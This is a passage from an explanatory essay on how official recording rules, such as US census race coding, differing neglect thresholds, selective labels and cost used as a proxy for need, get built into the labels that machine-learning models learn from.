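They also compared the 2019 American Community Survey with the 2021 survey, which used the new methods. Over those two years, the number of Hispanics recorded as white alone fell by about two thirds, while the number recorded as white and "some other race" grew about eightfold. Among people with Kenyan, South African or Zimbabwean ancestry, far fewer were recorded as "white alone" and far more as "black and white", though the absolute numbers were small.

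This evidence is indirect. The Bureau has not published the counts that its old methods would have given, or data that would let researchers identify the people it recoded, so Starr and Pao had to use answers to a separate ancestry question as a stand-in for the written origins. The question and the coding also changed together, so comparing 2019 with 2021 cannot separate their effects. Some people may have ticked more boxes because the new form prompted them to think about their ancestors.

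Even so, the new methods very likely account for most of the rise. The multiracial population grew from about 9 million to about 34 million between the two censuses. About seven tenths of that growth came from Hispanics, the group that the new coding affected most. The number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million.

The Bureau acknowledged in 2021 that its new methods had raised the count, but called them improvements, saying they reflected "more fully and accurately the complex details" of how people identify. According to Starr and Pao, it never explicitly defended the recoding itself. One could defend it by noting that people wrote these origins in answer to a question about race. Someone who writes "Cherokee" may be reporting something the tick box left out, and ignoring that answer would also be a choice about how to classify them.

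That defence is much weaker for Argentina and South Africa, where the program inferred a race from a country. It also conflicts with the Bureau's own definition of a person's race, which in 1994 was the one they "most closely identify" with. Starr and Pao object that origins are not identities. Someone with a Cherokee great-grandmother can write her down when a form asks about origins and still consider themselves white.

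The recoding can also affect civil rights enforcement. Since 2000, federal enforcement agencies have counted people recorded as white and one minority race as members of that minority. A white South African could therefore tick "white", be recorded in the census file as white and black, and be counted in the black population used to check for discrimination.

### The American standard since 2024

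The Census Bureau works within a standard that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for all federal data on race. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the standard's three versions. The first, in 1977, had four races and a separate category for Hispanic origin. It assigned people of mixed descent to whichever category best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 version gave preference to people's own descriptions of themselves and let them choose more than one race.

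In March 2024, OMB combined race and Hispanic origin into one question and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. It also required agencies to collect more detailed categories by default. NHPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025) explains that agencies must stop automatically classifying people who identify with Middle Eastern or North African groups as white. A Lebanese American can therefore be recorded as white in a file that follows the old standard and as Middle Eastern in one that follows the new.

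Both kinds of file will coexist for years. OMB (2025) confirmed in September 2025 that the 2024 version remained in effect, but agencies now have until September 28, 2029, to bring their forms into line, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. In March 2026, OMB (2026) moved the deadline for the agencies' compliance plans back another year, to March 2027. The standard could change again before then, since in December 2025 the government's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, announced a review of the 2024 changes.

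The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The Bureau argues that the constitutional purpose of a census is to divide seats in Congress among the states, and that this count should be "colorblind". NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that every census since the first, in 1790, has included race. Opponents say that dropping race would weaken enforcement of voting rights and anti-discrimination law.

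Starr, who had criticised the 2020 recoding, is one of those opponents. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports Starr's warning that the change could leave gaps in national statistics on how racial groups are faring. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026.

### What reaches a training set

Someone building a training set from many countries' records has a strong reason to use harmonized codes, and often the shortest ones, because a single column with four values is easier to use than 21 national codebooks. But a model cannot learn a distinction from that column if the column omits it.

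Suppose a developer trains a model to find people who need a place on a job scheme, and uses the first digit of the IPUMS employment code as the label. Kenya's discouraged workers would be labeled as not unemployed, although Kenya's own census counted them as unemployed, and the model would learn to rank people like them low. The IPUMS team chose this coding so that unemployment would mean the same thing in every country, not to judge who deserves help. By using the code as a label, the developer would make it a rule about who should get a place.

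Such choices are hard to see in the finished data. The harmonized column gives the same code, "not in the labour force", to a Kenyan who gave up looking for work and a French pensioner. The notes that explain the difference are on a website, and a model trained on the column doesn't receive them unless the developer adds them. Documentation standards for training data are meant to close this gap. Developers can also reuse the categories without the notes, as when they label photographs of faces with census races.

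IPUMS reduces the danger by keeping the source variables, so a developer who learns about the Kenyan workers can restore the original category and retrain the model. The public data from the 2020 US census record white South Africans as both black and white without showing which race they ticked and which the program added, so a developer can't restore their original answers.

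## How training absorbs a recording rule

When a developer pools records from several places, some cases that look alike carry different labels. Training averages these labels, so the model's score for each kind of case moves towards the share of those records labelled yes. The procedure does not distinguish a conflict between two offices' rules from a clerk's mistake or a real difference between cases.

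### One score for two rules

Suppose a hundred records have identical inputs, and 80 of them are labeled "neglect". If the model gives them all the score p, its average squared error is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is smallest when p = 0.8. The logarithmic penalty that most classifiers use is also smallest there. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for a case with inputs x therefore approaches P(y|x), the frequency of label y among the pooled records with those inputs.

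If the records come from several jurisdictions, each with an index j, that frequency splits into parts:

P(y|x) = Σⱼ P(j|x) P(y|x, j)

The term P(y|x, j) is how often jurisdiction j gives the label y to cases with inputs x, so it reflects that jurisdiction's recording rule. The term P(j|x) is the chance that a record with those inputs came from j. The score is therefore an average of the jurisdictions' rules, weighted by P(j|x). *Mixture Domain Adaptation to Improve Semantic Segmentation in Real-World Surveillance* (2022) derives the weights for the general case. Each weight is proportional to the source's share of the data multiplied by how common the input is within that source.

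In a hypothetical example, two offices grade each report from 1 to 5 for severity. Office A supplies 80 percent of the records and labels reports graded 3 or higher as neglect, while office B labels only those graded 4 or higher. Both offices receive the same mix of cases, and the model receives the severity grade but not the office.

| Severity | Office A's label | Office B's label | Score if A supplies 80% | Score if A supplies 40% |
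|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Not neglect | Not neglect | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Neglect | Not neglect | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4–5 | Neglect | Neglect | 1 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classes every severity-3 case as neglect, so it applies A's rule in both places. If A's share falls to 40 percent, perhaps because B has digitised its old files, the score drops to 0.4 and the model applies B's rule in both. It then stops classing severity-3 cases as neglect, although neither the cases nor the offices' definitions have changed.

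*Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) calls this kind of change, in which only the sources' mixing weights change, "source component shift". The law can cause it in child welfare data. Chor and colleagues note that states differ in their laws on expunging records, so a state that deletes old files sooner would have less weight in a pooled dataset.

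The shares also affect rankings. If investigators in both offices find another kind of case hard to judge and label it as neglect 60 percent of the time, it scores 0.6 whatever the shares are. A severity-3 case ranks above it when A supplies 80 percent of the records and below it when A supplies 40 percent.

A score of 0.8 looks like uncertainty about the family, but neither office is unsure about severity-3 cases. The usual accuracy test would barely show the problem. If a fifth of all cases have severity 3, the model's prediction differs from the recorded label only for B's severity-3 cases, which make up 4 percent of the pooled records. Its accuracy is 96 percent overall but only 80 percent at office B.

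The result also depends on both offices receiving the same mix of cases. If severity-3 cases were twice as common in B's files as in A's, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. They would have to be more than four times as common for the model to follow B's rule. Real states' definitions of neglect differ in more than their thresholds, so the weights could favour one state's rule for some families and another state's rule for other families.

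Many models learn from a single jurisdiction, so nothing in the data contradicts that jurisdiction's recording rule. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from one mid-sized American city to predict what would happen at each case's next hearing. Clerks often record what happens at a hearing only in free-text notes, so Rosen and Culotta wrote search patterns that turned the notes into twenty labels, such as "bond set" and "charges refused". If a clerk describes an event in words that the patterns miss, the training data treat the event as not having happened. Rosen and Culotta checked 100 entries and found no wrong labels, but they point out that the check could not count missing ones. The patterns depend on this court's abbreviations and habits, so using the method elsewhere would require rewriting them and retraining the model.

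Even a correctly extracted label can cover two different situations. In one domestic abuse case, the model estimated a 0.995 probability of a stay-away order at the first hearing, but the court issued none. The clerk noted that the court had no information about the victim. The label "no order" applies both when a judge sees no need for an order and when a judge cannot issue one.

### Inputs that give away the source

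Even when the data leaves out the office's name, other inputs that differ between offices can reveal it. Suppose only office B fills in a field for the child's school. A flexible model can then learn to set the threshold for neglect at 4 when the field is filled in and at 3 when it is empty, which would reproduce both offices' labels. But each threshold would depend on the form field rather than the office, so if a worker at office A happened to fill in the school, the model would apply B's standard to that family.

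*When More is Less* (2023) examined chest X-ray models trained to detect disease. The models' internal representations also distinguished four hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, even hospitals that had supplied no training images. Models trained directly to identify the hospital could do so from patches of eight by eight pixels. If one hospital records a disease more often than another, a model can use these traces of the hospital as a shortcut for predicting the label.

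The same problem appeared in health records with Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, for more than 1,000 diseases. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to process a person's diagnoses in order of age, as it would process the words in a text. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort.

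UK Biobank gathers diagnoses from hospital admissions, family doctors, cancer and death registers, and participants' own reports, but it doesn't have every source for every person and period. If someone's hospital records are missing, the diagnoses that only hospitals make tend to be missing together. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93 percent of cases, the rates were eight times higher. The model never received the source of a diagnosis as an input, but one of its developers told Diagnostics World News (2025) that it could infer where the data came from.

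### How much of the effect is illness

Some of the tenfold difference must be real. People who have been in hospital are on average sicker than people who haven't, and an operation or chemotherapy can lead to septicaemia. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some associations may reflect genuine paths from one diagnosis to another, but conclude that others appear to be artefacts of incomplete data. They don't estimate how much each contributes.

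The two are hard to separate because illness generates records. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) followed 297,861 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. A measurement of albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 32 percent of participants who later lost physical function and 51 percent of those who didn't. Doctors had been testing the first group more often, so a model could learn something about a patient's future just from whether a test was done.

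A better comparison for Delphi-2M would use only people whose hospital records UK Biobank had obtained in full. Among them, a difference between those with and without earlier admissions would mostly reflect illness. Any further difference between this whole group and people with missing hospital records would suggest an effect of recording.

UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70, and its data include no one who died before recruitment. Delphi-2M, which was trained on these data, therefore predicts almost no deaths before 40. It also underestimates the rates of cancers and other illnesses that often kill, because the data include only people who survived them long enough to join.

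Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model on 1.93 million Danes without retraining it. Its average AUC across diseases was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a later period of the British data. As described earlier for the Allegheny tool, guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model predicted mostly the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76.

This is good evidence that Delphi-2M learned a lot about disease. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register and the register of deaths, so they lacked the British mix of sources. If the model had ranked people mainly by clues to which source their records came from, its performance should have fallen much further. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the model made everyone's risk of septicaemia eight times too high.

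Before the test, Shmatko and colleagues also harmonized the Danish data by converting older codes to the British scheme, keeping only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, and removing codes that UK Biobank did not have. The test therefore shows that the model works on Danish records after researchers have made them resemble British ones. The small drop in AUC could have several causes, including the lack of Danish data on smoking, drinking and weight.

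How well a model transfers also seems to depend on what it predicts. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) trained models on Taiwanese health records and adapted them to American ones with a few examples. The models transferred well for heart attacks, pancreatic cancer and lupus, but admission to intensive care and readmission to hospital seemed to depend more on the institution. The experiments did not isolate the cause, but one explanation is that a heart attack is much the same event in both countries, while a readmission depends partly on when hospitals discharge people and how many beds they have.

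### Giving the model the jurisdiction

The direct remedy is to include the office as an input. In the neglect example, the model could then learn both thresholds exactly, and the shares would no longer matter. Someone would still have to choose which office's rule to apply to a family from an area neither office covers.

Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, tried this with records from four American hospital systems. Their models predict whether an antibiotic will work before the laboratory result arrives. They counted an "intermediate" result as a failure at every site because it does not justify using the drug at a standard dose. The sites still differed in one recording rule. Laboratories don't test every drug on every sample, and each site supplied its own rules for inferring the untested results. These inferences made up 7.1 percent of the labels at one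 site and 21.4 percent at another.

Adding the hospital as an input changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. The hospitals' rules may hardly have conflicted, or the model may already have been able to work out the hospital from the other inputs. A hospital could also have been quicker to record resistance for all its patients without this affecting the comparison, because Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues calculated the AUC within each hospital, where raising every patient's score equally leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

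The public version of the tool leaves the hospital out and instead lets users enter their local rate of resistance. It then shifts each prediction by the difference between the local rate and the rate in the training data:

logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

Here π is the overall rate of resistance, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the formula by training on three sites and predicting for the fourth. The formula brought predicted and observed rates closer together in 15 of 20 comparisons. For π, the researchers used the fourth site's true resistance rate, which in practice a hospital would have to estimate from past results.

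The formula assumes that resistance is the same thing everywhere and only its frequency varies, so it cannot correct for a difference in recording rules. Suppose the neglect example has equal numbers of cases at each severity. Neglect is then recorded in 56 percent of the pooled cases and 40 percent of office B's. Applying the formula for office B lowers the score of a severity-3 case from 0.80 to 0.68, which is still above the cut-off, although office B never records such a case as neglect.

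Another approach is to describe categories in words. Sweden revised its industry codes in 2007, splitting "recycling of metal waste and scrap" into four codes and merging three telecommunications codes into one. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025) replaced each code with its official description for the year of the record and turned the records of 6.9 million people into short biographies. Language models then used these to predict who would move to another municipality. The predictions were much better than chance, but every model compared used text, so the study doesn't show how much the descriptions improved on the codes. A description also wouldn't help when two offices use the same word for different things, as both offices in the example do with "neglect".

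### Moving a threshold

Changing a threshold can also alter conclusions about whether a model is fair. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed this with Adult, a dataset used in more than three hundred papers on algorithmic fairness. Adult comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and its label records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 24 percent of people in the dataset did, but only 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women.

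A simple model trained on the Adult dataset correctly classified about 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women. But so few Black people and women earned more than the threshold that a program predicting that nobody did would be right for about 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women. The model's higher accuracy for these groups therefore doesn't show that it serves them especially well.

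Adult contains only a yes-or-no income label, so Ding and colleagues traced the original survey records and rebuilt the dataset with actual incomes. They then moved the threshold between about $6,000 and $70,000 and trained new models at each step. They applied three standard methods for achieving demographic parity, meaning that the model predicts a high income equally often for each group. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, than with the threshold near $50,000. A researcher who used only the original $50,000 label could conclude that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly.

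The same $50,000 threshold also means something different in newer data. In the 2018 data that Ding and colleagues prepared as a replacement, about 37 percent of people earned more than that. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) examined how the choice of threshold and the rules for whom to include affect the newer data, and concluded that researchers need to report both.

Ding and colleagues also trained models on one American state and tested them on the others. Accuracy could rise or fall, and a model adjusted for parity in one state often lost it in another. One national model was right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 percent for separate state models. The label was defined the same way in every state, so a model can perform differently in a new place even when the recording rule is the same. A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that two places' rules conflict.

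### Four datasets with the same race names

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tried to separate conflicting rules from other causes. They took four photograph collections that developers use to check whether face recognition treats racial groups equally. All four use the categories Black, White, Asian, and Indian (or South Asian), which annotators in most such datasets assign by looking at the picture. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each collection, expecting it to learn the annotators' rule, and tested it on the other three.

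| Training data | People | Accuracy on own data | Average accuracy on the others | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| RFW | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% | 13.1% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 5.4% |

These losses could mean that annotators followed different rules, or that each dataset was too small to cover the variety of faces in the others. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. If small samples were the problem, these classifiers should have disagreed even more than those trained on the full datasets, since each had only a third as many faces.

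For three of the four datasets, classifiers trained on different thirds of the same dataset agreed with one another more than the four classifiers trained on the full datasets did, on every set of test faces. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the datasets' rules conflict. The exception was LAOFIW, which has the fewest faces, so its thirds may have been too small for a classifier to learn a stable rule.

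The control rules out small sample size better than it rules out skewed coverage. The three thirds of a dataset come from the same collection of photographs. If that collection contains few Ethiopians, all three classifiers may misjudge an Ethiopian face in the same way, and so agree.

The individual scores suggest that coverage explains part of the loss. The classifier trained on RFW was 89.5 percent accurate on BFW's faces, almost as accurate as BFW's own classifier, but the BFW classifier was only 81.1 percent accurate on RFW's. A conflict between the datasets' rules should lower accuracy in both directions, so the BFW classifier probably lost so much largely because BFW has only 800 people.

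Khan and Fu also gathered 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups and measured how far the four full classifiers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifiers agreed almost completely about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochi people (0.35), who live mainly in Pakistan and Iran. These figures are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, but they fit the difficulty with Brazil's *parda* category, where two countries' racial categories only partly overlap. The datasets mostly agree on typical members of a category and disagree on people near its edges.

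The classifiers are from 2021, but a more powerful one might not remove the conflict. If two groups of annotators follow different rules, a better model should reproduce each rule more exactly.

### Cases on which the rules agree

In the neglect example, both offices classify severity 1 and 2 as not neglect, so the pooled model scores those cases 0 regardless of each office's share of the data. Likewise, a model trained on one country's data should be reliable in another country for cases that any reasonable rule would treat the same way.

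In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) trained a small language model on Boston police reports to look for signs of mental illness, drug misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They then ran it on 2,977 incident logs from a British force, classifying each passage five times and combining the results. For each of the four problems, when the model found no evidence, a human reviewer agreed in more than 96 percent of the passages checked.

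The model was much less reliable when it did find evidence. It flagged hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental illness. It flagged 9.7 percent of incidents for homelessness, but Relins and Birks estimated the figure at 2.9 percent after correcting for the errors the reviewer found. They had seen similar over-flagging in Boston, and the reviewer noticed no errors caused by differences between American and British language. The false alarms therefore seem to come from the difficulty of the task rather than the move between countries.

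This is evidence against the idea that models always apply local rules to other countries' records, but the training labels came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than from Boston officers. GPT-4o-mini followed Relins and Birks's written definitions, and the reviewer then judged the British logs by similar standards. The study shows that a model can apply one explicit definition to texts from two countries, but it doesn't test what happens when American officials supply the labels and British officials judge the output.

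Control-room staff at the British force flag incidents by type, and these flags matched the logs poorly. Of 358 incidents flagged for mental illness, the model found no sign of it in 121. Another 220 incidents had strong evidence of mental illness but no flag. Some flags may be based on information missing from the log, such as earlier calls from the same address. Police also told Relins and Birks that busy staff apply the flags inconsistently. A model trained on the flags would have learned a mixture of mental illness, address histories and control-room habits.

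A model tuned on clinical notes from one country may also lose only a little accuracy on notes from another. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* tuned a model on notes from a hospital in Bern to recognise patients' other illnesses. On American notes, its score fell from 0.92 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staff in Bern often list a stroke patient's other illnesses together under risk factors rather than as separate diagnoses, and the model may have learned to rely on that layout.

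### Inputs with two meanings

So far, the two offices have labeled cases differently, but severity 3 has meant the same thing at both. In practice, the inputs are official categories too, so their meaning can also vary. For example, a count of a child's earlier referrals means something different in Vermont, where the hotline also takes calls about truancy.

*Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy, 2025) analyses this problem for doctors who use published research. A study reports how often an illness y occurs among people in a category w, such as a racial group as the study defined it. The doctor's records put the patient in a category x. The doctor needs P(y|x) but has only P(y|w), and the two can differ even if both categories have the same name. For example, the study may have asked people their race, while a clinic's receptionist judged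 it by eye. The paper does not assume that either classification is the true one.

Here, a prediction can fail even when the population is identical. This also distinguishes the problem from moving a model between American states, as Ding and colleagues did, where the survey measured everyone in the same way but the populations differed.

Two classifications can agree on most of a group's members and still give very different rates of illness. Suppose a study of 1,000 people puts 100 of them in group G, and 20 of those 100 fall ill. A clinic would also put 100 of the 1,000 in group G, but only 80 of them are the same people. If the clinic leaves out all 20 of the study's ill members and the 20 people it adds are healthy, the rate in its group is 0 percent. If the 20 ill members are all among the shared 80 and the 20 people the clinic adds are also ill, the rate is 40 percent. The clinic's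 rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent when the study's is 20 percent, provided the study found at least 20 ill people outside G.

More data of the same kind would not narrow that range, because it would not show how the two classifications relate to each other and to the illness. Venkataramani and colleagues suggest collecting this information when a classification changes, by recording people under both the old and the new scheme for a time. Without it, an analyst can assume that the rates differ by no more than some amount, but the accuracy of the prediction then depends on that assumption.

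The change in the American race standard could cause this problem in a training set. If a developer pools files from the old and new standards, the input "white" includes Lebanese Americans in only some of the files. The model then learns a single average relation between that input and the label.

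## When a record of what happened is used as a judgement

A model that learned one office's labels perfectly would only predict what that office would record. To turn the prediction into a decision, someone has to add a rule that isn't in the data. In Allegheny County, the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and the added rule, which may be sensible, is that a likely removal calls for an investigation.

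Training works the same way whether the label is a hospital bill, a judge's order or a considered opinion about who needs help, so developers can't tell from training that this step is missing. People often add the rule later, when a developer calls the output a "risk score" and staff start with the highest scores.

### Asking about a fact and asking about a rule

Using a factual record as a judgement assumes that people who agree on the facts will also agree on whether a rule was broken. This seems reasonable when the rule depends only on facts, as with a dress code that forbids short skirts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested the assumption with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The meal policy, for example,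 prohibited high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or comments and collected 20 labels per item in each condition. One group answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal had high sugar content, without seeing the policy. The researchers counted a violation if a person said any of the three features was present. Another group read the policy, said whether the meal violated it, and then picked the features that justified the answer.

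The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. People also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they were judging a violation. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5 percent of comments and 37.8 percent of meals, and on 63 percent of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

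The researchers told a third group about the setting before asking the factual questions, and its answers still differed from those of the people judging violations. They added this group because the people who saw the rule might have answered differently only because they knew more about the setting, since a skirt may seem shorter when one imagines it in an office. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons first.

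Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give close cases the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, because wrongly calling a skirt a violation may harm the wearer, while wrongly calling it short is just a bad description. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the results only partly fit it, because the gaps were larger for meals and dogs than for clothing and comments, where the judgement falls more directly on a person.

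The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against the direct judgements of violation. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40 percent label noise to the training data or removing 50 to 95 percent of the data.

Unlike random noise, factual labels push most items towards "violation", so collecting more of them would not remove the error. A more powerful model would not remove it either. The two used here, ResNet-50 and ALBERT, are small by current standards.

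The codes were invented, and the raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada who had no responsibility for the outcome. The researchers chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary meals and clothes. The accuracy result also depends on treating the direct judgements as the right target, but a school that wanted its sugar limit enforced strictly might prefer the factual labels.

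Administrative files contain both kinds of label. A hospital bill records an event, while a finding of neglect applies a rule, and the person making the finding usually knows what may follow. The experiment suggests a risk when a record moves from a low-stakes use to a high-stakes one. To guide treatment, a nurse might readily note that a parent smells of alcohol, but might hesitate if the note would count against the parent in court. A model trained on such notes to score parents would apply the looser standard used for treatment. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve officials.

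### Health cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product that predicted each patient's health care costs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to the article's opening, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

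According to Longterm Wiki, the product automatically identified patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and flagged those between the 55th and 96th for possible enrolment with their doctor's input. The researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

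The disparity arose because Black patients had less access to care. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, their care cost on average $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients each have four conditions, but one struggles to get appointments, so their care costs $1,800 less. A model that predicts both bills exactly will rank that patient lower, which is wrong if the ranking is used to decide who needs help.

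The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect check because it also comes from medical records. If patients with less access to doctors have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Costs also vary with local prices, so a model trained on bills from several regions could rank patients partly by where they live. Obermeyer and colleagues studied race rather than region, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

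The researchers tried several alternative models and judged them by how much they reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score. After publication, they offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, but this does not show how many companies changed what their products predict.

### Outcomes that depend on an investigation

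Hospitals have a bill for every patient they treat, but Allegheny County can see whether a child welfare referral led to a placement only if a call worker screened it in for investigation. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied this problem, known as selective labels, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, using 83,311 referrals to the county from 2010 to 2014, concerning 47,305 children. The problem also affects bail, because a court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant.

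Let X be the information in the county's databases, Y a placement, and D = 1 a decision to investigate. The county wants P(Y|X), the chance that any referral with that information leads to a placement. Training on investigated referrals instead gives P(Y|X, D = 1).

Suppose 100 referrals look identical in the databases. Call workers investigate ten because of something the caller said, and courts remove four of those children. The model learns a placement rate of 40 percent. Had all 100 been investigated, the rate could have been anywhere from 4 percent, if none of the other 90 led to a removal, to 94 percent, if all of them did. The records cannot narrow this range because nobody investigated those 90 referrals.

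Statisticians often correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the kinds of case that officials seldom investigate. This works only if officials investigated at least some cases of every kind and if, among cases with the same recorded information, the choice to investigate was unrelated to the outcome. The second condition can fail when officials based that choice on something the caller said that was never recorded.

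De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much this mattered by comparing the placement model with one that predicted call workers' decisions. Reassuringly, the placement model gave fairly low scores to referrals that workers would almost certainly have screened out, but few screen-outs were that predictable. When the researchers altered the data so that workers correctly screened out many more referrals, the placement model did poorly at scoring those referrals.

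Selective labels can also create differences between jurisdictions. Judges in two counties could apply the same standard for removing a child, but if hotline staff in those counties choose different kinds of families to investigate, the counties will supply different training data.

### Judgements that caseworkers keep out of the file

Officials may also deliberately leave their own judgements out of the record. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, observed and interviewed seven caseworkers at a Danish job centre in 2018 and 2019. The caseworkers had to put each unemployed person in the study into one of two legal categories: "2.2" for people who could take a full-time job within three months, and "2.3" for people who needed other help first.

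Among themselves, the caseworkers used many more categories. They spoke of "heavy" and "light" 2.2s, the "best" 2.3s, and "coming" 2.3s, who were waiting for the documents needed to change category. These distinctions affected how the caseworkers treated people. One invited only the best 2.3s to a course on job skills. Another told a woman classed as a "heavy" 2.2 to apply for two jobs in a fortnight, although the law required two a week, because the woman was already struggling and a sanction might have been too much for her.

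The caseworkers did not write these categories down, because people have a right to read their files and the caseworkers did not want them to find such descriptions. They also worried that a label would remain after someone had changed. One caseworker had taken over the case of a man whom a colleague called aggressive, and did not find him aggressive at all. The caseworkers knew that the centre planned to introduce AI predictions, and this made them even less willing to record their judgements.

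As a result, the official category can contradict what the caseworker believes. One man had not worked for eight years but was still classed as 2.2 because the documents needed for 2.3 were missing. A model trained to predict the official category would learn to categorise people like him as ready to work. Later employment records might correct this, but developers on the same project found that the most common recorded reasons for closing a category were "other" and a move to another category.

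Petersen and colleagues studied only one job centre, and nobody tested whether the informal categories would have improved predictions. A model might infer some of them from other data, such as years out of work, but the researchers did not know whether caseworkers considered everyone who had been unemployed for a long time "heavy".

Written case notes can contain more of this context, but they don't necessarily make outcomes predictable. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used records from an agency in the American Midwest to predict whether children would return to their parents. A model using standard risk scores was 86.4 percent accurate overall, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the children who did not return. A model using topics from case notes identified 35.7 percent. The samples were small (145 and 277 cases), and the method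 reduced each family's notes to 19 topics. A current language model could use much more of the text, but it would still lack the information that caseworkers chose to leave out.

### Measurement before prediction

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts these problems in one framework. It uses Y* for the outcome that decision-makers care about and Y for the proxy label in the data. The table lists the paper's five ways a proxy can mislead and applies each to Allegheny County.

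| Source of bias | How it arises | Allegheny example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the outcome of interest | Removal stands in for harm |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Services after an investigation may have prevented a removal |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only some decisions | Screened-out referrals have no observed placement outcome |
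| Selection bias | Characteristics of the case influenced past decisions | Call workers may have investigated some kinds of family more often |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both decision and outcome | The caller described an immediate danger |

Measurement error can occur even when the decision doesn't affect the outcome, as when a model rates comments that people have already written. The other four can occur only when the decision affects the outcome, as officials' decisions often do in welfare, medicine and the courts.

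The framework separates two steps that developers usually combine. In simplified notation:

Measurement: Ŷ* = Fₘ(X, D, Y)

Prediction: Ŷ = Fₚ(X)

The measurement step uses the available records to construct a stand-in, Ŷ*, for the outcome of interest, Y*. The prediction step trains a model to estimate Ŷ* for new cases. Held-back cases test only the prediction step, because no file contains Y*. A developer who uses placement, Y, as the label has chosen the measurement model Ŷ* = Y, perhaps without realising it.

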